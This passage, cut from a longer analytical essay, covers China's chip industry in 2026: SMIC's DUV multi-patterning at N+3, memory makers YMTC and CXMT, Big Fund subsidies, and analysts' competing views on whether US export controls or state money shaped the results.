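where the aperture measures how wide a cone of light the lens can gather, and k depends on the process and cannot go below 0.25. The best DUV machines use light of 193 nm and have an aperture of 1.35. With a realistic k of 0.28, they can print lines about 80 nm apart. EUV light has a wavelength of only 13.5 nm.

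SMIC's newest process, N+3, has wires 32.5 nm apart. A foundry can print wires this close together with deep ultraviolet (DUV) lithography by using multi-patterning, which splits one dense pattern into several sparser ones. It prints every second line, then shifts the pattern and prints the lines in between, which halves the distance between lines to about 40 nm. That is still too wide for N+3, so SMIC has to split the patterns for its tightest layers further.

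Each additional pass takes machine time, requires more etching and coating, and has to line up with the earlier passes to within a few nanometres. As Wccftech's *Huawei’s Kirin 9030 Chip Is Testing The Limits Of DUV-Based Multi-Patterning Lithography* explains, errors in the position of edges become more acute the further a foundry pushes the method. These errors reduce yield, the share of chips that work. If each extra pass ruined 2 percent of the remaining good chips, for example, ten more passes would cut yield to about 82 percent of its original level. The foundry would pay more for every wafer and get fewer good chips from it.

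In June 2026 STEEL Team, Ahmad and Wagner (2026) took apart Huawei's Kirin 9030 phone chip for the research firm SemiAnalysis. They found that SMIC's N+3 process matches the density of TSMC's N6, an improved 7 nm process, but with drawbacks in complexity, efficiency and process control. N+3's tightest wires are closer together than those in Intel's latest laptop chips, which are spaced at 36 nm. But wire spacing is only one dimension of a process, and Tom's Hardware's *SMIC's third-gen 7nm node shows smaller metal pitch than Intel 18A* concludes that N+3 does not really compete with the newest Intel and TSMC processes. According to Wccftech, the teardown firm TechInsights saw little change in the dimensions of the transistors themselves.

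SMIC is still at 7 nm, as people often say, but its technology has improved. It was shipping its first 7 nm chips by 2022, and four years later the teardown firms put its best process, N+3, in the same class. N+3 is clearly denser than the process before it, and SMIC managed that without EUV. In 2024 Lim mentioned reports that SMIC was working on a 5 nm chip for Huawei, but TechInsights' *HiSilicon Kirin 9030 Pro Process Flow Analysis* finds N+3 significantly less scaled than the 5 nm processes of TSMC and Samsung. Lee (2026), in *Huawei Kirin 9030 shows SMIC's 7nm gains and ongoing efficiency gap*, also describes a significant shortfall in efficiency against foreign rivals.

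SMIC doesn't publish its yield at this node. The process works, since Huawei sells phones with chips made on it, but Huawei may well be paying more for those chips than any customer with access to TSMC would.

### SMIC's record sales and what they consist of

SMIC's finances are much easier to check. In the third quarter of 2026, its revenue was $3.19 billion, a third more than a year earlier, and it ran its fabs at 97.3 percent of capacity, according to *中芯国际2026年第三季度业绩成色如何？* (2026), an analysis by the Chinese news site 凤凰网. Its gross margin rose from 22 to 29.9 percent over the year. SMIC ranks second in the world by 2025 sales among foundries that only make chips for other companies, according to the company's half-year statement, cited in *大赚28.5亿元！中芯国际，最新季度业绩公布* (文, 2026).

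Advanced AI processors do not appear to be the main reason. Consumer electronics made up 40.6 percent of SMIC's wafer revenue in that quarter, industry and cars 19.3 percent, and smartphones only 14.3 percent. Zhao Haijun, SMIC's co-chief executive, credited AI with pushing sales above the company's forecast. But according to Ma Jingjing (2026), *SMIC's Q3 net profit more than doubles as domestic chip substitution accelerates*, in the state-run Global Times, the products Zhao named were specialty memory, controllers and BCD chips, which are often used to manage power. Data centres need plenty of these, and SMIC can make them on older equipment.

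*SMIC posts record $3B quarter and hikes wafer prices* (James, 2026) calls SMIC China's only 7 nm-class foundry and argues that US sanctions have given it a captive AI market. SMIC does not say how many AI processors it makes. *China's chip push gains momentum as breakthroughs spread* (Ma Tong, 2026), in the Global Times, reports that Huawei has brought its next Ascend AI chip forward by three quarters, to early 2027. That might mean supply is improving, though companies can announce a date without having the chips.

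Hua Hong, the country's other large foundry, plans to use specialty processes at its new Wuxi fab rather than follow SMIC. Foundries tune these processes for things like high voltage instead of small size. ChinaTechNews' *Wuxi Pours 6 Billion Yuan into Massive Huahong Chip Expansion* (2026) gives a planned output of about 55,000 wafers a month and a completion date of December 2027. State-owned investors from Wuxi are putting more into the fab than the Big Fund is. They are paying $834 million for a 20 percent stake, and had already put 5.8 billion yuan into Hua Hong's previous project in the city.

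### Memory chips

The two memory makers, YMTC and ChangXin Memory Technologies (CXMT), have had the strongest results. Both had a record year in 2026, according to *The state of China's memory industry in 2026* (Downing, 2026).

YMTC makes NAND, the memory that keeps files when the power is off. The United States put it on a trade blacklist in December 2022, and in 2024 Lim still said this had derailed its challenge to Micron and SK Hynix. Its parent has since become very profitable. The recovery is easier to explain because NAND makers add capacity mostly by stacking more layers of memory cells, so they have less need for the finest lithography. The hard part is etching deep, narrow holes through the stack.

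CXMT makes DRAM, the working memory in phones, computers and servers. Its share of world DRAM revenue was 9 percent in the third quarter of 2026, up from 5 percent a year before, according to figures from the market research firm Counterpoint in the Korean news report *中 CXMT, 3분기 D램 점유율 9%…1년 만에 두 배 가까이 성장* (박, 2026). That puts CXMT fourth, behind Samsung with 38 percent, SK Hynix with 29 and Micron with 21. The climb has not been steady, since *CXMT sees rising global DRAM market share* (2026), published in September by the state newspaper China Daily, reported a 10 percent share for the second quarter.

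CXMT's revenue in the third quarter was 118.7 billion yuan, about seven times the figure a year earlier. Most of the increase came from a worldwide shortage. DRAM revenue across the industry rose 369 percent, while the amount of memory shipped grew by only about 4 percent. If CXMT had kept its old market share, its revenue would still have reached roughly 78 billion yuan. The other 40 billion or so came from market share it took from competitors. CXMT's gross margin of 89.5 percent is also a sign of the shortage, since no chipmaker can charge nearly ten times its production costs in a normal year.

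CXMT's technology has also advanced. In September the company announced mass production of its fifth-generation DRAM platform, Ma Tong reports. HBM is proving harder to make. *CXMT to start HBM3E production despite low yields amid tight domestic market* (Hess, 2026) says the company reportedly planned to begin making HBM3E with yields of only 20 to 30 percent. Tom's Hardware's *CXMT reportedly begins risk production of HBM3E memory* suggests that mass production could follow in 2027. Samsung and SK Hynix are meanwhile expanding supplies of the next generation, HBM4.

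Stacking explains part of the low yield. An HBM3E stack typically contains eight or twelve DRAM chips, and one bad chip or connection can spoil it. If the reported figure refers to finished eight-chip stacks, a 25 percent yield would imply a success rate of about 84 percent per layer, because 0.84 to the eighth power is about 0.25. Raising the rate per layer to 95 percent would lift the stack yield to 66 percent, so fairly modest improvements in the process could raise the yield substantially and quickly.

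As of late November, no Chinese company was making HBM in volume, according to Downing, although Huawei was shipping its own HBM without naming the manufacturer.

### Equipment and the lag in lithography

Naura, which Phase I backed, and AMEC are the best-known Chinese makers of chip equipment. Both sell etching machines, which remove material from the wafer, and machines that deposit thin films on it. The controls have forced SMIC to rely on DUV with multi-patterning, which requires more etching and deposition steps, and this has enlarged the market for the tools that Chinese companies make best.

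An etching machine treats the whole wafer at once, but a lithography machine has to place each new pattern within a few nanometres of the previous one while the wafer moves at high speed. That takes an extremely precise light source, lenses and moving stage, which ASML gets from specialised suppliers it has worked with for decades. A Chinese competitor would have to develop the suppliers as well as the machine. The Big Fund's first two phases spent little on equipment, so they did not help much.

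Even China's state media acknowledge the weakness. *China prioritizes full-chain semiconductor push in new five-year plan* (Chi, 2026) cites Zhang Xiaorong, head of a Beijing technology research institute, who said the main problems are lithography machines, chip-design software, and high-end materials and components. Zhang said Chinese alternatives exist in many other segments but perform less well. Components matter because a machine assembled in China may still depend on foreign parts. Fortune Precision, the Chinese parts maker behind the Compart purchase, told its investors that foreign companies had long monopolised the core technology for gas delivery.

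### Separating subsidies from the other causes

The companies had several kinds of help at once. SMIC received $1.5 billion from Phase II, its largest single investment, and also depended on imported lithography machines. It gained customers because of the controls, including Huawei, which could no longer use TSMC. By the third quarter of 2026, Chinese buyers provided 90.8 percent of SMIC's revenue. Linghao Bao, an analyst at the research firm Trivium China, told Lim in 2024 that the controls were making Chinese companies more willing to look for domestic suppliers.

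SMIC was shipping 7 nm chips in 2022, before Phase III existed, so Phase III cannot have paid for them. Most of its equipment investments are also too recent to have affected any chip now on sale. The earlier phases could have contributed, but state money and a DUV machine can't have been enough alone, because HSMC had plenty of state money and a DUV machine too. SMIC also had experienced engineers and working fabs before the Big Fund existed.

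The case for state money is strongest in memory chips. The first two phases of the Big Fund together own 23.35 percent of YMTC, nearly as much as its largest shareholder, an investment company from Hubei province. These investors stayed through the heavy losses of 2023, when few private investors would probably have done the same for a company on a US blacklist. Phase II holds 8.73 percent of CXMT, which started in the city of Hefei, and the fund's big memory investment of 2023 was in Changxin Xinqiao, which belongs to the same group. Without such backing, the two firms might not have survived long enough to benefit from the memory shortage. The shortage had nothing to do with Chinese policy, and profits from it now pay for much of what the state used to fund. *CXMT cashes in on the DRAM shortage* (Wang, 2026) describes these profits as giving CXMT more resources for its expansion into HBM.

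A proper test of the subsidies would compare funded companies with similar ones that got nothing. China has few such pairs, because the fund bought into the leader or a close rival in almost every part of the industry, from foundries and memory to packaging, equipment and design software. The same companies also gained customers because of the export controls at about the same time, so nobody can tell from their results how much SMIC would have grown with only the subsidies or only the controls.

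High-bandwidth memory (HBM) may be the best test of whether money or access to tools is the main constraint. CXMT has large profits, state shareholders and Chinese customers eager for AI memory, but it faces restrictions on importing critical equipment. If its HBM yields stay near 25 percent through 2027, those restrictions are the most likely reason, and more subsidies would do little to raise yields in the short run. For now, the low yield is weak evidence that the restrictions are to blame, because new memory products often start with low yields even at companies that can buy any equipment they need.

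## Whether subsidies can overcome export controls: Gregory Allen and other analysts

Gregory Allen, who studies AI and chips at the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, argued in May 2023 that more money would probably not get China past the export controls. In his paper *China's New Strategy for Waging the Microchip Tech War*, he connected the controls to the corruption at the Big Fund and argued that the controls had removed the best-known remedy for wasted subsidies. He has since revised parts of the argument, and other analysts dispute much of it.

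### Why Allen expected more waste

Allen starts with two old problems of industrial policy. One is information asymmetry: officials usually can't tell which companies will use public money well, because the companies know far more about their own abilities. The other is crony capitalism, in which well-connected firms and corrupt officials capture the money. Dongxihu district's faith in HSMC is a good example of information asymmetry, and the contracts Zhao Weiguo gave his business partner come close to cronyism.

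Japan, South Korea and Taiwan dealt with both problems through export discipline, giving state support mainly to firms that sold successfully abroad. Foreign buyers have no reason to favour an official's friends. If a firm's exports grow, its products are probably good, and an official can track exports without understanding the technology. Demanding customers also teach their suppliers, and exports gave firms from small countries the volume they needed to produce cheaply.

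China used a looser version. The World Trade Organization had banned export subsidies before China joined, so Beijing relied more on foreign companies that built plants in China and brought technology and management. Chinese chipmakers still had foreign customers, many of whom assembled phones and computers in China. Allen worried that these customers were leaving. Apple had cancelled an order for YMTC's memory chips, Dell planned to stop buying Chinese chips by 2024, and Qualcomm, which provided about a fifth of SMIC's revenue, was reportedly thinking of dropping SMIC.

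Before the October 2022 controls, a Chinese toolmaker could improve one type of machine and sell it to a fab that imported all the others. Allen argued that under the controls, Chinese firms would need a complete set of advanced machines before they could make chips at 16 nm or below, so one good machine would be nearly useless alone. With so many steps to master at once and few foreign customers, extra money would be more likely to enrich corrupt officials than to produce leading firms. An unnamed US official told Allen that the subsidies already exceeded what the industry could productively absorb, though the official had an interest in believing this because the US government had imposed the controls.

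Allen acknowledged that China's home market was big enough for competition to eliminate weak firms in some industries, and that Beijing's tolerance of waste had helped produce the electric-car maker BYD. He also thought that funding an industry heavily and then backing the winners could work in chip design, where starting a company is fairly cheap. Fabs and equipment makers cost too much for this approach, so the state has to choose a few in advance.

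### What the company closures show

Allen writes that most of the government's chosen "winners" go bankrupt. His evidence for poor choices includes the 2022 arrests and the closure of 3,470 Chinese chip companies in the first eight months of 2022, compared with 1,397 in all of 2020.

The closures look much smaller beside the number of companies that opened. *Great Leap Nowhere* (2023), by Elliot Ji, then a doctoral candidate at Princeton, reports more than 58,000 new chip-related firms from January to October 2022, over 13,000 of which had switched from unrelated businesses. But the passage then mentions the NDRC's warning about inexperienced chip companies, which came in October 2020, so the count is probably from 2020 too. In that case, about 94 percent of these firms would have survived those eight months even if every company that closed had been one of them. If Ji's date is right, new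 firms outnumbered closures by more than ten to one in 2022.

The count also doesn't show which of the closed companies had received state money. The Big Fund's Phase I invested in only 23 chip companies, according to the Taipei Times, and the best known of them are still in business. The closures are good evidence of a speculative rush into chips, but almost no evidence about the fund's choices. HSMC and Unigroup support Allen's argument better, because they were expensive bets that failed.

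### What changed after the Mate 60

In August 2023 Huawei launched the Mate 60 Pro, a phone with a 7 nm processor made by SMIC. Two months later, in CSIS's *In Chip Race, China Gives Huawei the Steering Wheel*, Allen conceded that the export controls had so far failed in one of their aims. They were meant to push Chinese chipmaking back to nodes older than 14 nm, but SMIC had advanced to 7 nm.

SMIC already owned most of the machines, so it had not needed to master every step. Industry sources told Allen that a fab can sometimes reuse more than 90 percent of its 14 nm equipment at 10 nm and below. An earlier US rule had blocked only items "uniquely required" for the more advanced nodes, so it covered almost none of the equipment. Between November 2020 and April 2021, US officials approved licences worth nearly $42 billion for SMIC's suppliers. Chinese companies also kept buying from Japan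 and the Netherlands after October 2022. China's imports of chipmaking equipment rose from $2.9 billion in June and July 2022 to $5 billion in the same months of 2023.

Allen was right that Chinese toolmakers could not equip an advanced fab. Experts told him that together they could make fewer than 10 percent of the types of advanced machines that a 7 nm fab needs. But he wrongly assumed that SMIC would soon have to rely on those toolmakers.

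A calculation in the October paper also makes subsidies look more useful than they did in May. If SMIC made 35,000 wafers a month at 7 nm and charged $10,000 for each, roughly what Apple had paid TSMC, a year's output would cost $4.2 billion. Phase III of the Big Fund could pay for about 11 years of that output. SMIC's costs are probably higher than TSMC's, so the real figure might be larger. Still, a government that cares more about having the chips than about their price can afford to subsidize poor yields, as long as SMIC can get and maintain the machines it needs.

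### Why cars and solar cells turned out differently

China has spent about as much per year on electric cars as on chips. Kennedy (2026), in *The Power of Innovation*, estimates at least $231 billion in support for electric cars from 2009 to 2023, and gives $142 billion for chips from 2014 to 2023. That is about $15 billion a year for cars and $14 billion for chips. The chip figure comes from Boston Consulting Group and the main US chip industry association, and is more than twice what any other government in their comparison spent. (Scott Kennedy, who also works at CSIS, mistakenly attributes the whole sum to the Big Fund.)

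China now leads the world in electric cars, while Kennedy calls its advanced chip industry a "disruptive failure". The chip industry has improved but remains far behind the leaders, and Chinese subsidies and foreign restrictions have disrupted the industry worldwide. Kennedy thinks China does best in industries with moderate technical barriers, where companies can learn through small improvements and cut costs by producing on a huge scale. Complacent foreign rivals also help. Foreign carmakers hesitated over electric cars for years, whereas the leading chip companies guard their advantage closely.

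Allen reached a similar conclusion by comparing chips with solar cells. In *China's Challenge to American AI Leadership*, Allen (2025) told a US Senate subcommittee that Washington had never restricted solar manufacturing equipment, and that China came to dominate both the cells and the machines that make them. Naura is a leading Chinese supplier of tools to both the solar and chip industries, but chip tools are far harder to make, and China still lags in making them. Allen argues that the technical and market complexity of each part of the chip industry predicts China's progress better than the strictness of the controls does. He cites a 2024 analysis by Bernstein Research, which expected China to beat its 2025 targets in chip design and manufacturing but thought it might miss them in equipment and materials.

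But Washington restricted lithography machines partly because they were so difficult to copy, which makes it hard to tell whether China is behind because of the machines' complexity or because of the controls.

Customers decided where most of the car subsidies went, much as foreign customers do under export discipline, whereas the Big Fund's managers chose companies themselves. By Kennedy's figures, nearly four-fifths of the car money took the form of rebates and sales-tax exemptions, which helped a carmaker only when somebody bought its car.

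In his 2025 testimony, Allen said that China's home market alone is large enough for its firms to reach an efficient size, which was not true of South Korea or Taiwan. This only partly weakens his 2023 argument. Home sales can give SMIC enough volume, but they put little pressure on it to improve, because Chinese firms that can't use TSMC have almost nowhere else to buy 7 nm chips.

### The leading edge or a secure supply

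Kennedy judges China mainly by how far it trails the world's leaders. Chinese companies account for 4.5 percent of global chip sales and American ones for just over half. US chip firms spend 17.7 percent of their revenue on research and development, compared with 9.2 percent for Chinese firms. Because the leaders keep advancing, Kennedy thinks the gap in AI chips could widen even while China improves. The memory makers' profits later in 2026 do little to change this assessment, since they came largely from a shortage.

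Paul Triolo, a technology consultant, cares more about whether China can keep making chips if Washington cuts it off. By this standard, a 7 nm chip with a very low yield can still be a success. In *Innovation under Pressure* (American Affairs, 2026), he says the US strategy of controlling choke points has failed. He predicts that by 2028 every new Chinese fab will be able to run with half its tools made in China, which would have seemed inconceivable in 2022.

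But Triolo concedes that full independence from American technology is "quite distant". SMIC reportedly gets fewer than ten working Ascend AI chips from a wafer with room for about 60. Triolo argues that Huawei can partly compensate with more memory and faster connections between chips, so comparing single processors is misleading. That is fair, but larger systems need more chips, which must come from the same limited supply of wafers.

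The same subsidies can succeed by Triolo's standard and fail by Kennedy's. Kennedy's standard is closer to the purpose of the controls, which is to hold back Chinese AI, while Triolo's is closer to what Beijing has wanted since 2018, when US restrictions nearly bankrupted ZTE.

Ji suggests that China might catch up without taking the lead because officials want results before their next promotion, so they fund factories and neglect basic science. The Big Fund's low early spending on equipment and materials fits this pattern. Photoresist, the light-sensitive coating used in lithography, draws on decades of work by American, Japanese and European chemists, and China still has to import all but the simplest kinds.

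But catching up requires less original science than leading. Allen noted in 2023 that Chinese toolmakers can concentrate on methods that foreign firms have already shown to work. Ji also thought the US blacklist might have destroyed YMTC's prospects, but the company has since had a record year. Ji's explanation fits lithography and materials much better than memory.

### Waste as a method of selection

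Most of these analysts treat failed companies as waste. In *The Accomplishments and Contradictions of China's Semiconductor Industrial Policy* (2025), Ming-yen Ho argues that this waste also helps produce strong companies. Ho wrote the article as a fellow of the University of California's Institute on Global Conflict and Cooperation (IGCC).

Ho's explanation begins with the rivalry between local governments, which back their own chip companies even when another city already has better ones. Much of the money goes to firms that can't compete nationally. But having so many producers pushes prices down, which forces the survivors to cut costs, and subsidies for products such as phones and electric cars create more customers for chips. Companies get better as they produce more, and the central government eventually backs the strongest. CXMT emerged this way in Hefei, as did YMTC in Wuhan, which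 also lost the money it put into HSMC.

This seriously challenges Allen's view, because memory fabs are the sort of expensive project he thought the method wouldn't work for. China launched three major memory companies in 2016, and two are now large producers. The third, Fujian Jinhua, nearly went out of business after the United States restricted its equipment purchases in 2018 (McGuire 2025, *Protecting the Foundation*). That is a better record than Allen's remark about bankrupt winners suggests.

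However, Ho picks out the survivors in hindsight and doesn't weigh their value against the cost of all the failures. His other example of a local success, the Shenzhen toolmaker SiCarrier, is weak because Triolo considers it neither technically nor commercially proven. The method also needs several real competitors, which China has in older chips but not in advanced foundries.

Beijing seems to want more central direction. The Strategist's *China strengthens state direction in latest semiconductor-industry push* (2024) attributes the state's closer control of Phase III to US-led sanctions and to fraud and corruption under the earlier model. Triolo describes a shift towards Huawei, which works with about 2,000 companies across the supply chain and has the planning agency's backing, while the Big Fund plays a supporting role. He also criticises the fund for scandals, bureaucracy and slow spending.

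Huawei should be harder to fool than a fund manager, because it understands the technology and needs chips that work. That helps with information asymmetry but could make favouritism worse. Huawei poaches engineers from other firms, and SMIC has given Huawei most of its advanced capacity under pressure from the central authorities. Triolo reports growing resentment in the industry. If Huawei backs the wrong supplier, few people will be able to overrule it.

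### What would have happened without the controls

In CSIS's *China’s Localization Drive in Semiconductors Gains Impetus from Allied Chip Export Controls*, Allen's colleagues Sujai Shivakumar, Charles Wessner and Thomas Howell argue that the controls made Chinese customers willing to buy Chinese chips and tools, which subsidies had failed to do. They say these customers had been reluctant because foreign products were better, but the risk of losing foreign supplies changed their minds. Triolo gives the same explanation and adds that YMTC and CXMT, cut off from American machines, helped the Chinese toolmakers AMEC and Naura improve by using their equipment in production.

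In 2023, Allen described a trap for toolmakers, who can't improve without customers but struggle to attract them until their tools improve. He expected the controls to keep Chinese firms in that trap. Executives told him at the time that Chinese toolmakers were unlikely to supply even 5 percent of the market at 28 nm within three years. Naura alone now reportedly supplies 60 percent of one type of furnace used in SMIC's 28 nm production. That is only one kind of machine, but it suggests the executives were too pessimistic.

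It is harder to say when Chinese toolmakers began to gain ground, because estimates of their share of the home market conflict.

| Estimate | Period | Chinese toolmakers' share |
|---|---|---|
| Doug Fuller of Copenhagen Business School, cited by Allen | 2020 | 8.5 percent |
| Fuller | January to October 2022 | 25 percent |
| McGuire | 2023 | 14 percent |
| Shivakumar, Wessner and Howell | Before the controls tightened | 10 to 15 percent |
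| Shivakumar, Wessner and Howell | 2024 to 2025 | Rose from 25 to 35 percent |

If Fuller is right, a large part of the rise came before the October 2022 controls, while McGuire's figure implies that most of it came afterwards. The estimates may be based on different measures. Even the earlier growth may be partly due to American pressure, since YMTC and its suppliers had more than 800 people working on replacing American technology from 2019, before any significant controls applied to the company.

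China had also planned to replace foreign equipment long before the controls. CSIS's *The True Impact of Allied Export Controls* lists the goals of Made in China 2025, which included making immersion DUV machines by 2025 and EUV machines by 2030. Shivakumar, Wessner and Howell say toolmakers beat the plan's 30 percent target, but the 30 percent goal in the CSIS list applies to equipment for 20 to 14 nm chips, and most of the recent gains were probably in tools for older nodes.

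In his 2025 testimony, Allen agreed that the controls had made China keener to replace foreign tools, but said that wanting to do so is different from being able to. He said the controls have "both helped and hindered" Chinese firms. Without them, American toolmakers could have kept training Chinese fabs and, in some cases, doing contract research on advanced processes for them. Tesla's Shanghai factory shows how much a foreign company can teach its future rivals. More than 95 percent of its parts now come from China, and its suppliers also serve other carmakers. SMIC reportedly ordered an EUV machine in 2018, and Allen thinks Chinese chipmakers might now be level with the world leaders, or close to it, if they had been free to buy such equipment.

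Much of this disagreement is about whether to focus on China's chipmakers or its toolmakers. Without the controls, the chipmakers would probably be stronger today and the toolmakers weaker. Allen gives more weight to the chips China can't make now, while his colleagues give more weight to the tools it may be able to make later.

CSIS's *The Limits of Chip Export Controls in Meeting the China Challenge* also objects that the controls reduce the revenue that pays for the industry's research. Allen replies that global demand for chips determines how many advanced machines toolmakers sell, so fabs elsewhere buy the ones China can't. His argument is more convincing for the industry as a whole than for an American toolmaker that loses a Chinese customer to a Japanese rival.

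Ryan Fedasiuk and Julia Torres think the controls work but leave a large loophole. In the American Enterprise Institute's *The Lithography Loophole* (2026), they say the EUV ban has held and estimate China's capacity, evidently for advanced chips, at 1 to 2 percent of the US-led industry's. But Chinese buyers accounted for 70 percent of ASML's immersion DUV sales in 2024, or about 90 machines worth $5 billion to $7 billion. By July, their *In the Chip War, Export Bans Have Worked* (2026) was warning that Huawei was close to making advanced AI chips by the millions.

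Fedasiuk and Torres's estimate that one year's purchases could support several million 7 nm wafers is best read as an upper limit. Triolo puts SMIC's advanced capacity at roughly 70,000 wafers a month, or 840,000 a year, and steps other than lithography can also hold up production. But if Fedasiuk and Torres are broadly right, China has used its money to get around the controls mainly by buying foreign machines.

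That would leave China exposed if the sales stopped. The machines need specialised maintenance about every six months, and ASML often provides it. Fedasiuk and Torres want to end both sales and servicing of any DUV machine that can make advanced chips. McGuire, who helped develop US export controls while in government, says that China probably couldn't keep its DUV machines running without ASML, and that a fab with only Chinese equipment could probably make chips no more advanced than 90 nm.

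Triolo is more optimistic about Chinese tools. He reports that YMTC already has an all-Chinese line for advanced storage memory, a type of chip that depends less on fine lithography, and he thinks further restrictions would only speed up the replacement of foreign equipment. Whether he is right depends on how long SMIC could keep its imported lithography machines running and whether Chinese ones would be ready by then.
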